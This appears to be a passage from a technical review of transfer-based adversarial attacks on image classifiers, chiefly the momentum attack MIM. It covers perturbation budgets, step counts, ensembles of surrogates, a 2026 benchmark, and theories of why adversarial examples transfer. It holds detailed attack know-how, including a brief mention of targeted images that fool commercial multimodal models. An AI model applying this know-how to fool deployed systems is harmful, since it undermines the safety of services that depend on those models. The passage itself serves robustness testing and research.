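The same paper compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16. Ten people each looked at 40 altered images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. This shows that attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in how altered their images look. Because everyone had to pick exactly half the images, the percentages rank the attacks but do not measure how visible each one is.

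A norm bound guarantees that no brightness value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Anyone can check this by comparing the two images, and the bound gives every attack the same set of permitted changes. But it does not restrict how the changes are arranged. Raising every value by 16 makes a photograph slightly brighter, while alternately raising and lowering neighbouring pixels by 16 covers a clear sky with grain, even though both changes have the same maximum and the same PSNR. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) reported that sign perturbations become visible at about 15 levels and L-BFGS perturbations at a maximum change of about 100. The researchers judged this by eye. A sign perturbation covers the whole image evenly, while L-BFGS makes large changes to only some of the pixels.

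Perceptual distance measures are meant to capture visible differences that the norm misses. LPIPS, for example, compares the features a trained network computes from the original and perturbed images, and a higher value means the images look less alike. At a perturbation size of 16/255, Dai and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.289 for MIM and 0.155 for PGD. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 23 transfer attacks on five perceptual measures and found that almost all the attacks did worse than PGD.

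Dai and colleagues objected that this comparison favours weak attacks. PGD looks cleaner at 16/255, but its average success rate there was only 32%. They instead varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates. Stronger attacks reached 32% with much smaller budgets and then scored better than PGD on the perceptual measures. Both comparisons are valid, depending on the tester's goal. A tester with a fixed budget should expect MIM to leave more visible traces than PGD, while one who wants to know how small a change can fool the victim should vary the budget. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that the perceptual measures only approximate human judgement.

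They also showed that perceptual distortion can vary under a fixed budget. Their method adds a penalty for pushing pixels to the limit. Applying it to MIM at 16/255 lowered LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, from 0.289 to 0.198 and slightly raised the success rate, from 42.9% to 44.2%. The largest change to any pixel usually stayed at 16/255, but fewer pixels probably changed by that much.

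Testers can instead give each image its own budget, an approach that *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) attributes to Sharif and others. A busy photograph of foliage can hide more noise than a clear sky. However, individual budgets make results from different studies harder to compare. For most tests it is simpler to report several fixed budgets, such as 4, 8 and 16, and to describe the largest as a small change that leaves the subject recognisable, not as an invisible one.

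### How success grows with the budget

Dong and colleagues varied the perturbation size from 1 to 40, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the victim. The success rate on the victim grew roughly in proportion to the perturbation size for FGSM, I-FGSM and MIM, and it grew fastest for MIM. On the surrogate, the success rates of the two iterative attacks quickly reached 100% as the perturbation size increased, while FGSM became less effective at large sizes.

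The step size in this study was fixed at 1, so the number of steps grew with the budget. At a budget of 1, all three attacks take the same single step and produce the same image. At a budget of 40, the iterative attacks take 40 steps. The curves therefore show the combined effect of a larger budget and more steps.

The budget can also change which attack works better. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, compared an iterative attack with TTP, a method that trains an image generator for each target label. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, TTP did better at a budget of 16/255 (79.6% against 75.9%) but worse at 8/255 (37.5% against 44.5%). A ranking measured at 16/255 may therefore not hold for a tester who cares about smaller changes.

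### The number and size of the steps

Untargeted attacks conventionally use ten steps. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a budget of 16, using every number of steps from 1 to 10. With one step, I-FGSM and MIM are both identical to FGSM. As the number of steps increased, I-FGSM's transfer gradually fell, while MIM's stayed high. At ten steps, MIM fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time, against 22.8% for I-FGSM. Both attacks fooled the surrogate equally often at every number of steps, so white-box results alone would not have shown this difference.

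More steps do not always make I-FGSM transfer worse. In *LGV* (2022), its transfer from an ordinary network peaked at around 50 steps for all the victims tried. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that extra steps can also reduce the transfer of momentum-type attacks such as MIM, and they recommended plotting transfer against the number of steps. This plot takes little extra computation, because a tester can save the image at several points during one long run. However, this works only if the step size is the same whatever the total number of steps. Under the rule $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$, a 20-step run takes smaller steps from the beginning than a ten-step run, so its tenth image differs from the ten-step result.

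That rule suits short runs. Under it, a pixel in a 300-step run could reach the limit only by moving in the same direction at every step. Wang and colleagues kept the step at 1.6/255 for their 300-step targeted attacks, so the steps add up to 30 times the budget. Zhao, Liu and Larson used a step of 2 for runs of the same length and found that the exact value made little difference.

### The momentum weight

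Dong and colleagues tested decay factors from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.1, again with Inception v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps. As the decay factor increased, transfer to each of three other models rose until about $\mu = 1$ and then fell.

The weights in the accumulator suggest why. At $\mu = 0$ the attack is I-FGSM. At $\mu = 2$ the first gradient has a weight of $2^{t-1}$ at step $t$, and all the later ones together have a weight of

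$$2^{t-2} + \dots + 2 + 1 = 2^{t-1} - 1$$

The first gradient can therefore outweigh all the others combined, making the attack behave much like FGSM. Between these extremes, new gradients can change the attack's direction while earlier ones still influence it.

The best value of $\mu$ may depend on the length of the run. With $\mu = 1$, the newest gradient has a tenth of the total weight after ten steps but only 1/300 after 300, so a long run becomes slow to change direction. With $\mu = 0.9$, the newest gradient's share never falls below a tenth. Dong and colleagues kept $\mu = 1$ for competition runs of up to 40 steps, but they studied the effect of $\mu$ only in ten-step runs. A tester who plans a much longer run should try a few values.

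### Why targeted attacks need more steps

A targeted attack has to make an unseen model predict one particular label out of a thousand. Zhao, Liu and Larson argued that this requires features of the target class that many models use, and that the attack needs many steps to build them up.

Early tests used too few steps to show this. In the 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues described, one team ran ten-step targeted attacks built on single models, with hit rates close to zero on other models. For their winning entry, Dong and colleagues used 40 steps when the budget was below 8 and 20 steps when it was larger. Zhao, Liu and Larson later ran targeted attacks for up to 300 steps with a budget of 16. The table shows how often examples made on ResNet-50 produced the target label on three other models.

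| Loss | Steps | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 26.9% | 17.3% | 2.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 100 | 39.4% | 27.3% | 3.8% |
| Cross-entropy | 300 | 42.6% | 30.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit | 20 | 29.3% | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Logit | 100 | 63.3% | 55.7% | 7.2% |
| Logit | 300 | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |

The logit loss is the negative of the target label's logit. It does only slightly better than cross-entropy at 20 steps, but much better by 300. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the logit runs, and its 300-step results for these three models were within 1.5 points of the originals.

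Zhao, Liu and Larson explained the gap by the size of the gradient. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target's logit is $p_* - 1$, where $p_*$ is the target's probability, so it shrinks towards zero as the attack succeeds. The derivative of the logit loss is always −1. For MIM as published, this explanation is incomplete. With $l_*$ for the target's logit, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

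$$\nabla_x J = (1 - p_*) \Big( \sum_{j \neq *} \frac{p_j}{1 - p_*} \nabla_x l_j - \nabla_x l_* \Big)$$

MIM normalises the gradient, which cancels the shrinking factor $1 - p_*$. The gradients of cross-entropy and the logit loss then differ only in direction. Cross-entropy lowers the rival labels' logits as well as raising the target's, while the logit loss only raises the target's. Shrinkage matters again once the computer rounds $p_*$ to 1, because the target's term then disappears from the gradient.

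All the attacks in the table combined momentum with two other techniques, one of which was input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient is computed. Momentum by itself hardly helped. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), targeted MIM examples made on ResNet-50 with the logit loss fooled Inception v3 0.1% of the time after both 10 and 400 steps. Input diversity alone reached 1.5%. A near-zero targeted result from plain MIM is therefore weak evidence that the victim model is robust.

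Stopping early can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Using several surrogates at once, Zhao, Liu and Larson found that a more elaborate loss called Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps, but lost by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100. Longer runs are practical. On a single Tesla P100, a graphics processor from 2016, 300 steps took about three seconds per image, or 50 minutes for a thousand images.

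Three hundred steps is now the usual choice, including in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. Using more may bring little improvement. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted adversarial images on six commercial models that accept both pictures and text. The mean success rate was 69.5% at 100 steps, 85.5% at 300, 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500.

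### Rounding, compression and resizing

The attack works on fractional brightness values, but image files usually store whole numbers. With a budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6, a pixel's final change is 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16 levels in either direction, unless the pixel reaches the end of the brightness scale. Rounding alters these changes by at most 0.4, so it should seldom matter. With a budget of 1, ten steps of 0.1 produce changes such as 0.2 and 0.4, which rounding removes. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warned that rounding away small changes can make even the surrogate's answer correct again.

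Some programs cut off the fraction instead of rounding. A pixel that should rise from 100 to 112.8 then becomes 112, and one that should fall to 87.2 becomes 87, so the whole picture gets slightly darker. The tester should round explicitly before saving.

PNG files preserve the rounded values exactly. JPEG compression can weaken the perturbation by discarding fine detail, and can push some values past the budget. The tester should load the saved file, check its distance from the original, and measure success on that file instead of on the array in memory.

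Many victim models resize and crop their input before classifying it. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so a rise of 16 in one can cancel a fall of 16 in the next. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) applied each victim's own preprocessing to the finished adversarial example. For ResNet-50, this meant resizing the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeping the central 224 by 224, which discards about 23% of the picture. Wang and colleagues instead resized all images from 299 by 299 to 224 by 224 for the benchmark, so success rates from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

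*Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well targeted examples survive such processing, using a budget of 16/255 and 100 steps. Without disturbance, most attacks succeeded almost every time. The table gives the range of success rates across VGG-19, ResNet-34 and a vision transformer. The combined disturbance enlarged the image by 15%, rotated it by 5 degrees and distorted its perspective.

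| Attack | Blur | JPEG at 50% | Rotation by 10° | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3–9.3% | 2.1–31.3% | 4.2–43.8% | 0% |
| MIM | 66.7–77.1% | 62.5–87.5% | 16.7–72.9% | 0–2.0% |
| PGD with EOT | 87.5–91.7% | 89.2–100% | 40.3–79.2% | 22.9–27.1% |
| IGSA | 87.5–97.2% | 91.9–100% | 75.0–96.7% | 27.0–50.8% |

MIM withstood blur and compression far better than PGD, but it failed almost completely under the combined disturbance. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over randomly altered copies of the image. Zhang and colleagues' attack, IGSA, draws 20 random disturbances at each step, shifts each in the direction that most weakens the attack, and then adjusts the image to withstand them. IGSA took about 17 times as long as MIM.

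Their theory predicts that, if the loss near the image is convex, EOT would need roughly 350 million times as many samples as IGSA to find the most damaging disturbance. The measured advantage was much smaller. Under the combined disturbance, IGSA scored 50.8% on ResNet-34, compared with 22.9% for PGD with EOT, but on the vision transformer the scores were 27.0% and 26.7%. These results may also come from few images. All of MIM's success rates on VGG-19 and ResNet-34 are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 images per model, so a single image would shift a result by about two percentage points.

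## Testing transfer to an unseen model, and why momentum helps

A transfer test measures how often adversarial examples made on one model fool another model whose weights the tester does not have. It has five steps:

1. Choose a set of images and one or more surrogates that use the same labels as the victim.
2. Run the victim on the unaltered images and record its mistakes.
3. Make one adversarial example per image on the surrogates, and check how often the examples fool them.
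4. Save the examples as ordinary image files.
5. Run the victim on the saved files and count the wrong labels.

The mistakes on unaltered images show how many of the mistakes in the final count are unrelated to the attack. If the examples do not fool even the surrogates, the attack is too weak or the program has a bug, and a low success rate on the victim is little evidence of robustness.

The tester should also record which surrogate weights the test used, because a name such as "ResNet-50" covers several models. Wang and colleagues recommended the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, PyTorch's library of image models, noting that they were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust.

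With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Comparing two attacks on the same images is more precise, because only the images on which their results differ affect the comparison. If one attack alone succeeds on 30 images and the other alone succeeds on 20, the difference is one point with a standard error of 0.7, so it could easily be chance. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran each attack ten times and reported standard deviations of at most 1.6 points in their main comparison. Those deviations reflect only the randomness in the attacks, not the choice of images.

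### The 2017 results

Dong and colleagues generated examples on each of four normally trained models and tested them on the other three. They used a perturbation budget of 16, ten steps and 1,000 photographs that every model had classified correctly. The table gives MIM's success rate for each pairing, with I-FGSM's in brackets. The last column gives the mean for three adversarially trained models.

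| Surrogate | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | – | 48.8% (22.8%) | 48.0% (19.9%) | 35.6% (16.2%) | 12.7% (6.0%) |
| Inception v4 | 65.6% (35.8%) | – | 54.9% (24.7%) | 46.3% (19.3%) | 15.6% (6.5%) |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 69.8% (37.8%) | 62.1% (20.8%) | – | 50.6% (22.8%) | 20.9% (7.5%) |
| ResNet-152 | 53.6% (26.7%) | 48.9% (22.7%) | 44.7% (21.2%) | – | 18.9% (8.1%) |

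Momentum at least doubled I-FGSM's success rate in ten of the twelve pairings of normally trained models, and raised it by more than 80% in the other two. Success rates across all twelve averaged 52.4% for MIM, 28.6% for FGSM and 24.2% for I-FGSM. Momentum barely reduced success on the surrogates, which MIM still fooled at least 98.5% of the time.

Transfer also depends on the choice of surrogate, and it is not symmetric. Examples made on Inception-ResNet v2 fooled Inception v3 69.8% of the time, but examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception-ResNet v2 only 48.0% of the time. A tester who tries only one surrogate can therefore get a low success rate because of the surrogate rather than the victim's robustness.

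The adversarially trained models were much harder to fool. Their training used ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed models to the training data. When MIM used a single surrogate, its success rate was at most 26.1% on any of these models.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

An example that fools several models is more likely to fool another one. Dong and colleagues therefore attacked several surrogates together by adding up their logits. With $K$ surrogates and weights $w_k$ that sum to one, the combined logits are

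$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, l_k(x)$$

The attack computes the cross-entropy loss from these combined logits and then runs the usual MIM loop. All the surrogates must list the labels in the same order. A surrogate whose logits are larger in scale has more influence, even if the weights are equal.

The alternatives are to average the surrogates' probabilities or their losses. The drawback of averaging probabilities is that it weights each surrogate's loss gradient in proportion to the probability that surrogate still assigns to the correct label, which follows from the derivative of the logarithm. If one surrogate assigns that label 90% and another assigns it 1%, the first gets about 99% of the weight, so the second has almost no influence on the attack until the first one's probability falls.

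Averaging losses treats the surrogates equally, but it differs from combining logits in another respect. Let $\bar p_j$ be the probability of label $j$ computed from the combined logits. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_k w_k \Big( \sum_j \bar p_j \, \nabla_x l_{k,j} - \nabla_x l_{k,y} \Big)$$

With averaged losses, each surrogate's own probability $p_{k,j}$ replaces $\bar p_j$. One surrogate might then push a picture of a cat towards "fox" while another pushes it towards "dog". Combining the logits pushes the picture towards the same wrong labels on all the surrogates, which could help on an unseen model.

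To choose between the three methods, Dong and colleagues held out each of the four normally trained models in turn and attacked the other three. For MIM, combining logits beat averaging probabilities by 2.6 to 4.6 points on the held-out model, and beat averaging losses by 4.4 to 8.7 points.

The next table gives the success rates on held-out models for attacks that combined the surrogates' logits. Attacks on normally trained victims used three surrogates and 10 steps, while attacks on adversarially trained victims used six surrogates and 20 steps.

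| Held-out victim | FGSM | I-FGSM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (first version) | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (second version) | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

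MIM fooled the held-out Inception v3 87.9% of the time, but held-out adversarially trained models only 23.3% to 40.3% of the time. A tester with only normally trained surrogates would probably do worse against the adversarially trained models, because the six surrogates used against each one included the other two. Dong and colleagues also won the NIPS 2017 attack competitions with ensembles of this kind.

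MIM still transferred poorly in targeted tests, even with a larger budget of 48. It produced the chosen label 11.4% to 17.6% of the time on held-out normal models and less than 1% of the time on held-out adversarially trained models.

### The 2026 benchmark

By 2026 there were more than a hundred transfer attacks, many of them tested under different conditions. Wang and colleagues ran them in one framework, TransferAttack. In the main tests they made examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 images and tried them on 13 models:

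- **Convolutional networks.** ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3.
- **Vision transformers,** which process an image as a sequence of patches. These were ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin.
- **Defences.** AT is an adversarially trained model. HGD, NRP and DiffPure try to remove the perturbation before classification. RS, or randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote.

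The published average for each attack covers all 13 models, including the surrogate. The table breaks this average down by model group and adds an average that excludes the surrogate.

| Attack | Surrogate | Other convolutional (3) | Transformers (4) | Defences (5) | Published average | Without surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
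| MIM | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% | 38.1% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| PGN | 98.7% | 86.8% | 67.3% | 57.8% | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% | 90.4% |

The published averages include the surrogate, which reduces FGSM's lead over I-FGSM from 7.0 points to 2.6. The lead shrinks because more than a quarter of I-FGSM's average comes from the surrogate, the one model whose gradients it used.

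The adversarially trained model distorts the averages in another way. FGSM had a success rate of 40.0% on it, I-FGSM 39.7% and MIM 40.6%. These attacks differ much more on other models, so they are unlikely to be equally effective here. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified example as a success, even if the model also misclassified the original image, so most of the 40% is probably errors that the model makes without any attack. In their targeted tests, where such errors rarely count as successes, every attack except OPS produced the chosen label on this model at most 0.3% of the time.

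Anyone who knows the error rate on clean images, $c$, can correct for it. If the images that the model first got wrong stay wrong, the success rate among the rest is

$$\frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

where $r$ is the published rate. Suppose the adversarially trained model misclassifies 39% of the clean images. MIM's 40.6% then becomes about 3%, and the 60.9% that OPS achieved becomes about 36%. The published figures make OPS look half as effective again as MIM, but on the corrected ones it is more than ten times as effective.

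Attacks with similar averages can also work well against different models. TIM, an attack that smooths the gradient to imitate shifted copies of the image, averaged 38.8%, almost the same as MIM. It fooled DiffPure 32.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% for MIM, but did worse than MIM on three of the four transformers. The column for the type of model under test is therefore more useful to a tester than the average.

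Averages for ensembles also need care, because they can include the surrogates. Wang and colleagues' plain ensemble used all four convolutional networks as surrogates and averaged 66.8% with them included, but 52.2% on the other nine models. MIM from ResNet-50 alone averaged 27.7% on the same nine, so the three extra surrogates nearly doubled transfer. Wang and colleagues concluded that equal weights are suboptimal and that methods which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients do better. Their figures hardly support this, because the four methods they cite averaged between 43.2% and 52.6% on the nine models, and only one beat the plain ensemble, by 0.4 points.

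### Averaging more gradients

Most of the attacks that beat MIM in the benchmark keep its accumulator and change the gradient that goes into it. Variance tuning, the method in VMI-FGSM, samples other images near the current one. It adds a correction to the gradient equal to the difference between the mean gradient at the samples and the gradient at the current image:

$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla_{x'} J(x', y)\big] - \nabla_x J(x_t, y)$$

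In Wang and colleagues' formulation, adding the correction cancels the current gradient, so the attack uses the mean gradient of the neighbourhood.

Input transformation methods alter the image before each gradient is computed. One is DIM, the input diversity method from the discussion of targeted attacks. Admix blends in a small part of an image from another class, and the block shuffle and rotation method rearranges pieces of the image. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) averages the loss over several transformed copies, then updates the image with the ordinary MIM rule. OPS, the strongest attack in this category, combines transformations with random perturbations.

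These methods need much more computation than MIM. Qiu and colleagues counted 10 gradients per image for MIM, 200 for VMI-FGSM and 400 for PGN. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) describes a variant of OPS that computes a gradient for every combination of $N_e$ random perturbations and $N_p$ transformations, plus one for the current image. With ten of each, it would compute 101 gradients per step. Wang and colleagues asked researchers to report how much computation their methods use. Giving MIM 200 steps would match VMI-FGSM's computation, but the comparison would still be unfair because extra steps can reduce MIM's transfer.

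More elaborate methods sometimes do worse. The benchmark lists 21 gradient-based attacks after VMI-FGSM, and ten of them had lower averages than VMI-FGSM. One was AdaMSI-FGM, the attack with adaptive momentum and a convergence proof, which averaged 39.9%. Wang and colleagues attributed such cases to unfair comparisons in earlier papers, which left out strong baselines.

### Do steadier directions explain the gain?

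Dong and colleagues' main explanation is that momentum keeps the attack moving in a steadier direction. They argued that two models have similar decision boundaries (the surfaces where the predicted label changes) around any image, but that each model also has small regions where it alone gives a wrong label. I-FGSM easily gets stuck in such a region on the surrogate, but a steadier direction can carry the image past it.

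To test this, "Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average over 1,000 images was higher for MIM than for I-FGSM.

This confirms that momentum steadies the direction, but the formula almost guarantees that result. With $\mu = 1$, each new accumulator is the old one plus a single gradient. Even if all the gradients had equal length and were at right angles to each other, the similarity between successive accumulators would be

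$$\sqrt{\frac{t}{t+1}}$$

after $t$ steps, or about 0.95 after nine. Successive gradients, which I-FGSM uses directly, would have a similarity of zero. The measurement therefore cannot show that steadiness causes transfer.

The tests of the decay factor are more informative because they show that transfer falls when $\mu$ is raised above 1, even though this gives the early gradients still more weight and makes the direction steadier. FGSM, which never changes direction, also transfers less well than MIM. Steadiness can only be part of the explanation, because the attack must also respond to new gradients.

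### Do larger perturbations explain it?

Dong and colleagues also suggested that steadier steps cancel less, which gives the perturbation a larger $L_2$ norm and may help transfer. MIM does use more of its budget, but size alone is not enough for good transfer. FGSM already produces the largest perturbation possible under the same maximum norm, because it moves every value by the full budget, except those that reach the end of the brightness scale.

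The results under an $L_2$ budget support the same conclusion. The one-step version uses the whole budget in a single step, so MIM's perturbation can be no longer than the one-step perturbation. In transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, the one-step version succeeded 41.0% of the time, the iterative version without momentum 39.9%, and the version with momentum 67.6%.

Perturbation size could still explain some of the difference in transfer between I-FGSM and MIM. Measurements by Dai and colleagues imply that MIM's perturbations were about 20% larger than PGD's at the same budget. Dong and colleagues found that transfer grows roughly in proportion to the budget. If it also grows in proportion to the $L_2$ norm, a 20% larger perturbation would raise I-FGSM's success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to about 27%, well below MIM's 48.8%. This estimate is rough because the figures come from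 different experiments. A direct test would raise I-FGSM's budget until its perturbations matched MIM's in $L_2$ norm, then compare transfer.

### The comparison with training

Dong and colleagues extended the idea of overfitting and compared making an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogates correspond to the training data and an unseen victim to new data.

If the comparison holds, using more surrogates should reduce overfitting, and an attack without momentum should benefit most. The 2017 results are consistent with this. FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM on average with one surrogate, but I-FGSM beat FGSM on all four held-out models with three, by 7.6 to 26.4 percentage points. MIM's success rate was 2.2 times I-FGSM's on average with one surrogate, but only 1.2 to 1.6 times with three.

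The success of input transformations also fits the comparison with training, since they resemble the data augmentation that helps trained models generalise. The comparison is weakest for momentum. Momentum mainly speeds up training, and optimising the surrogate's loss faster would not obviously reduce overfitting to the surrogate. AI-FGTM, an attack based on the popular training optimiser Adam, averaged 36.3% in the 2026 benchmark, slightly less than MIM.

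### Do flatter maxima explain it?

Many researchers now attribute good transfer to flat maxima, where the loss is high and stays high when the image changes a little. Suppose the surrogate's loss falls by $cd^2/2$ at a distance $d$ from its peak, and the victim's loss has a peak of the same shape half a unit away. At the surrogate's peak, the victim's loss is then $c/8$ below its maximum. This gap is 1.25 for a sharp peak with $c = 10$ and 0.125 for a flat one with $c = 1$.

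Several attacks search for such places directly. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) maximises the lowest loss in a small region around the example. PGN maximises the loss minus a penalty for steep gradients nearby. NCS, by Qiu and colleagues, maximises the average loss at sampled points minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and also searches the neighbourhood for unfavourable points.

Qiu and colleagues compared flatness and transfer for nine attacks on 100 images. They measured flatness by loss slope, the average change in loss per unit of distance between the example and points sampled around it. A lower slope means a flatter region. The table shows five of the attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

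| Attack | Loss slope | Standard deviation of loss | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 0.440 | 0.408 | 58.3% |
| EMI-FGSM | 0.369 | 0.395 | 79.1% |
| RAP | 0.065 | 0.394 | 79.6% |
| PGN | 0.100 | 0.394 | 89.4% |
| NCS | 0.063 | 0.394 | 94.0% |

Across the nine attacks, the rank correlation between slope and transfer was −0.90 on ResNet-50 and −0.87 on Inception v3. Qiu and colleagues reported correlations of −0.92 and −1 for the standard deviation and concluded that it was the better indicator. Recalculating from the values in their table gives about −0.88 and −0.95, which makes the standard deviation slightly worse than the slope on ResNet-50.

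The correlation is strong, but some attacks don't fit it well. RAP's loss slope is less than a fifth of EMI-FGSM's, yet the two transfer almost equally well. RAP is about as flat as NCS but transfers 14 points less. The flattest attacks also tend to use many more gradients than MIM, and averaging those gradients could improve transfer for reasons other than flatness.

The evidence is weaker still for momentum, because the nine attacks do not include I-FGSM, so the comparison does not show whether momentum leads to flatter maxima. MIM had the steepest slope of all the attacks on both surrogates, so if momentum does flatten the loss, it does so less than the later methods.

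Theory does not settle the matter either. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, acknowledged that there was little theoretical analysis of the link between flatness and transferability, and Qiu and colleagues said much the same a year later. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) later bounded how badly an attack can do on unseen models. The bound depends on how well the example fools the surrogates, how sharp the loss is around it, and how much the surrogates differ from the victims. A flatter example has a better worst-case guarantee but need not transfer better. If the victims differ greatly from the surrogates, flatness may not help much.

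A flat region is also useless if the loss there is low. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) calls it a significant challenge to keep the loss high while flattening it.

Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, argued that flatness at the end point is not enough. Their attack draws a straight line from each sampled point towards lower loss, averages the loss at five places along it, and also raises that average. It transferred better than PGN by 0.9 to 1.8 points on average over eight victims, depending on the surrogate. That is a modest gain from addressing what they called the primary cause of poor transfer. The attack also needs six gradients for each sampled point.

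### Momentum as averaging

A simpler explanation is that momentum averages out the parts of the gradient that change from one point to the next. Suppose one pixel's gradient at each step is a constant 0.1 plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single gradient has the same sign as the constant part about 63% of the time. The sum of ten gradients has the right sign about 85% of the time, and the sum of 20 about 93%.

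I-FGSM bases each step on one gradient, while MIM combines more gradients as it runs, up to ten, with almost no extra computation. Attacks that sample the neighbourhood, such as VMI-FGSM, average many gradients at every step. The order of I-FGSM, MIM and VMI-FGSM in the benchmark matches the number of gradients they combine. Combining fewer gradients also explains why a very large $\mu$ does harm, since it favours the first few.

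Another attack in the benchmark, GI-FGSM, takes several large trial steps to fill the accumulator, then begins the real attack with that momentum. If averaging matters, GI-FGSM should do better than MIM, whose first steps rely on only one or two gradients. Excluding the surrogate, GI-FGSM averaged 40.1%, against 33.1% for MIM. The larger trial steps may have helped in other ways, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

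These explanations overlap because averaging can also produce steadier directions, larger perturbations and perhaps flatter maxima. A researcher could separate them by matching I-FGSM and MIM on one property at a time, such as the $L_2$ norm or the loss slope, and checking whether the difference in transfer remains.

### Why adversarial examples transfer at all

Averaging helps only if the constant part of the surrogate's gradient also raises the victim's loss. Demontis and others examined when this happens in a 2019 paper, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* Let $g$ be the surrogate's gradient and $h$ the victim's. If the victim's loss is roughly linear, a step of $L_2$ length $\varepsilon$ along $g$ raises it by

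$$\varepsilon \, \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|_2} = \varepsilon \, \|h\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Transfer therefore depends on how well the gradients align and on how sensitive the victim is. Demontis and others added a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss surface varies, and found that simpler surrogates with smoother losses often gave better transfer.

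This helps explain why transfer is not symmetric. When the surrogate and the victim swap roles, the angle between their gradients stays the same, but the victim's sensitivity changes. In the 2017 results, Inception v3 was the most easily fooled victim for every surrogate, which suggests it was more vulnerable than the others.

The formula does not explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and others proposed that images contain patterns that really help to predict the label but can be reversed by small changes. People do not notice these patterns, but models trained on similar data tend to learn the same ones. An attack that changes such a pattern will then fool many models.

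To test the idea, they altered images so that a model gave each one a chosen wrong label, then relabeled the images to match. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new model trained only on these images still classified unaltered test images far better than chance, so the small changes must have carried useful information about the labels. Adversarial examples also transferred best to the architectures that learned the most from these images.

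The 2026 benchmark provides evidence about this explanation, although Wang and colleagues did not design it as a test. DRA, one of its attacks, fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely, then runs MIM on it. This raised the average excluding the original surrogate from 33.1% to 85.8%. Since the attack loop stayed the same, the improvement must come from the surrogate's gradients, as one would expect if transferable perturbations exploit patterns in the data rather than peculiarities of one model.

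The results for transformers also show that a low transfer rate for MIM is poor evidence that a model is robust, especially when its architecture differs from the surrogate's. MIM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled other convolutional networks 49.6% of the time but transformers only 22.8% of the time. OPS, with the same surrogate and the same budget, fooled the transformers 94.8% of the time, so the two types of model do share weaknesses that MIM mostly missed.

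## The method's place in robustness benchmarks

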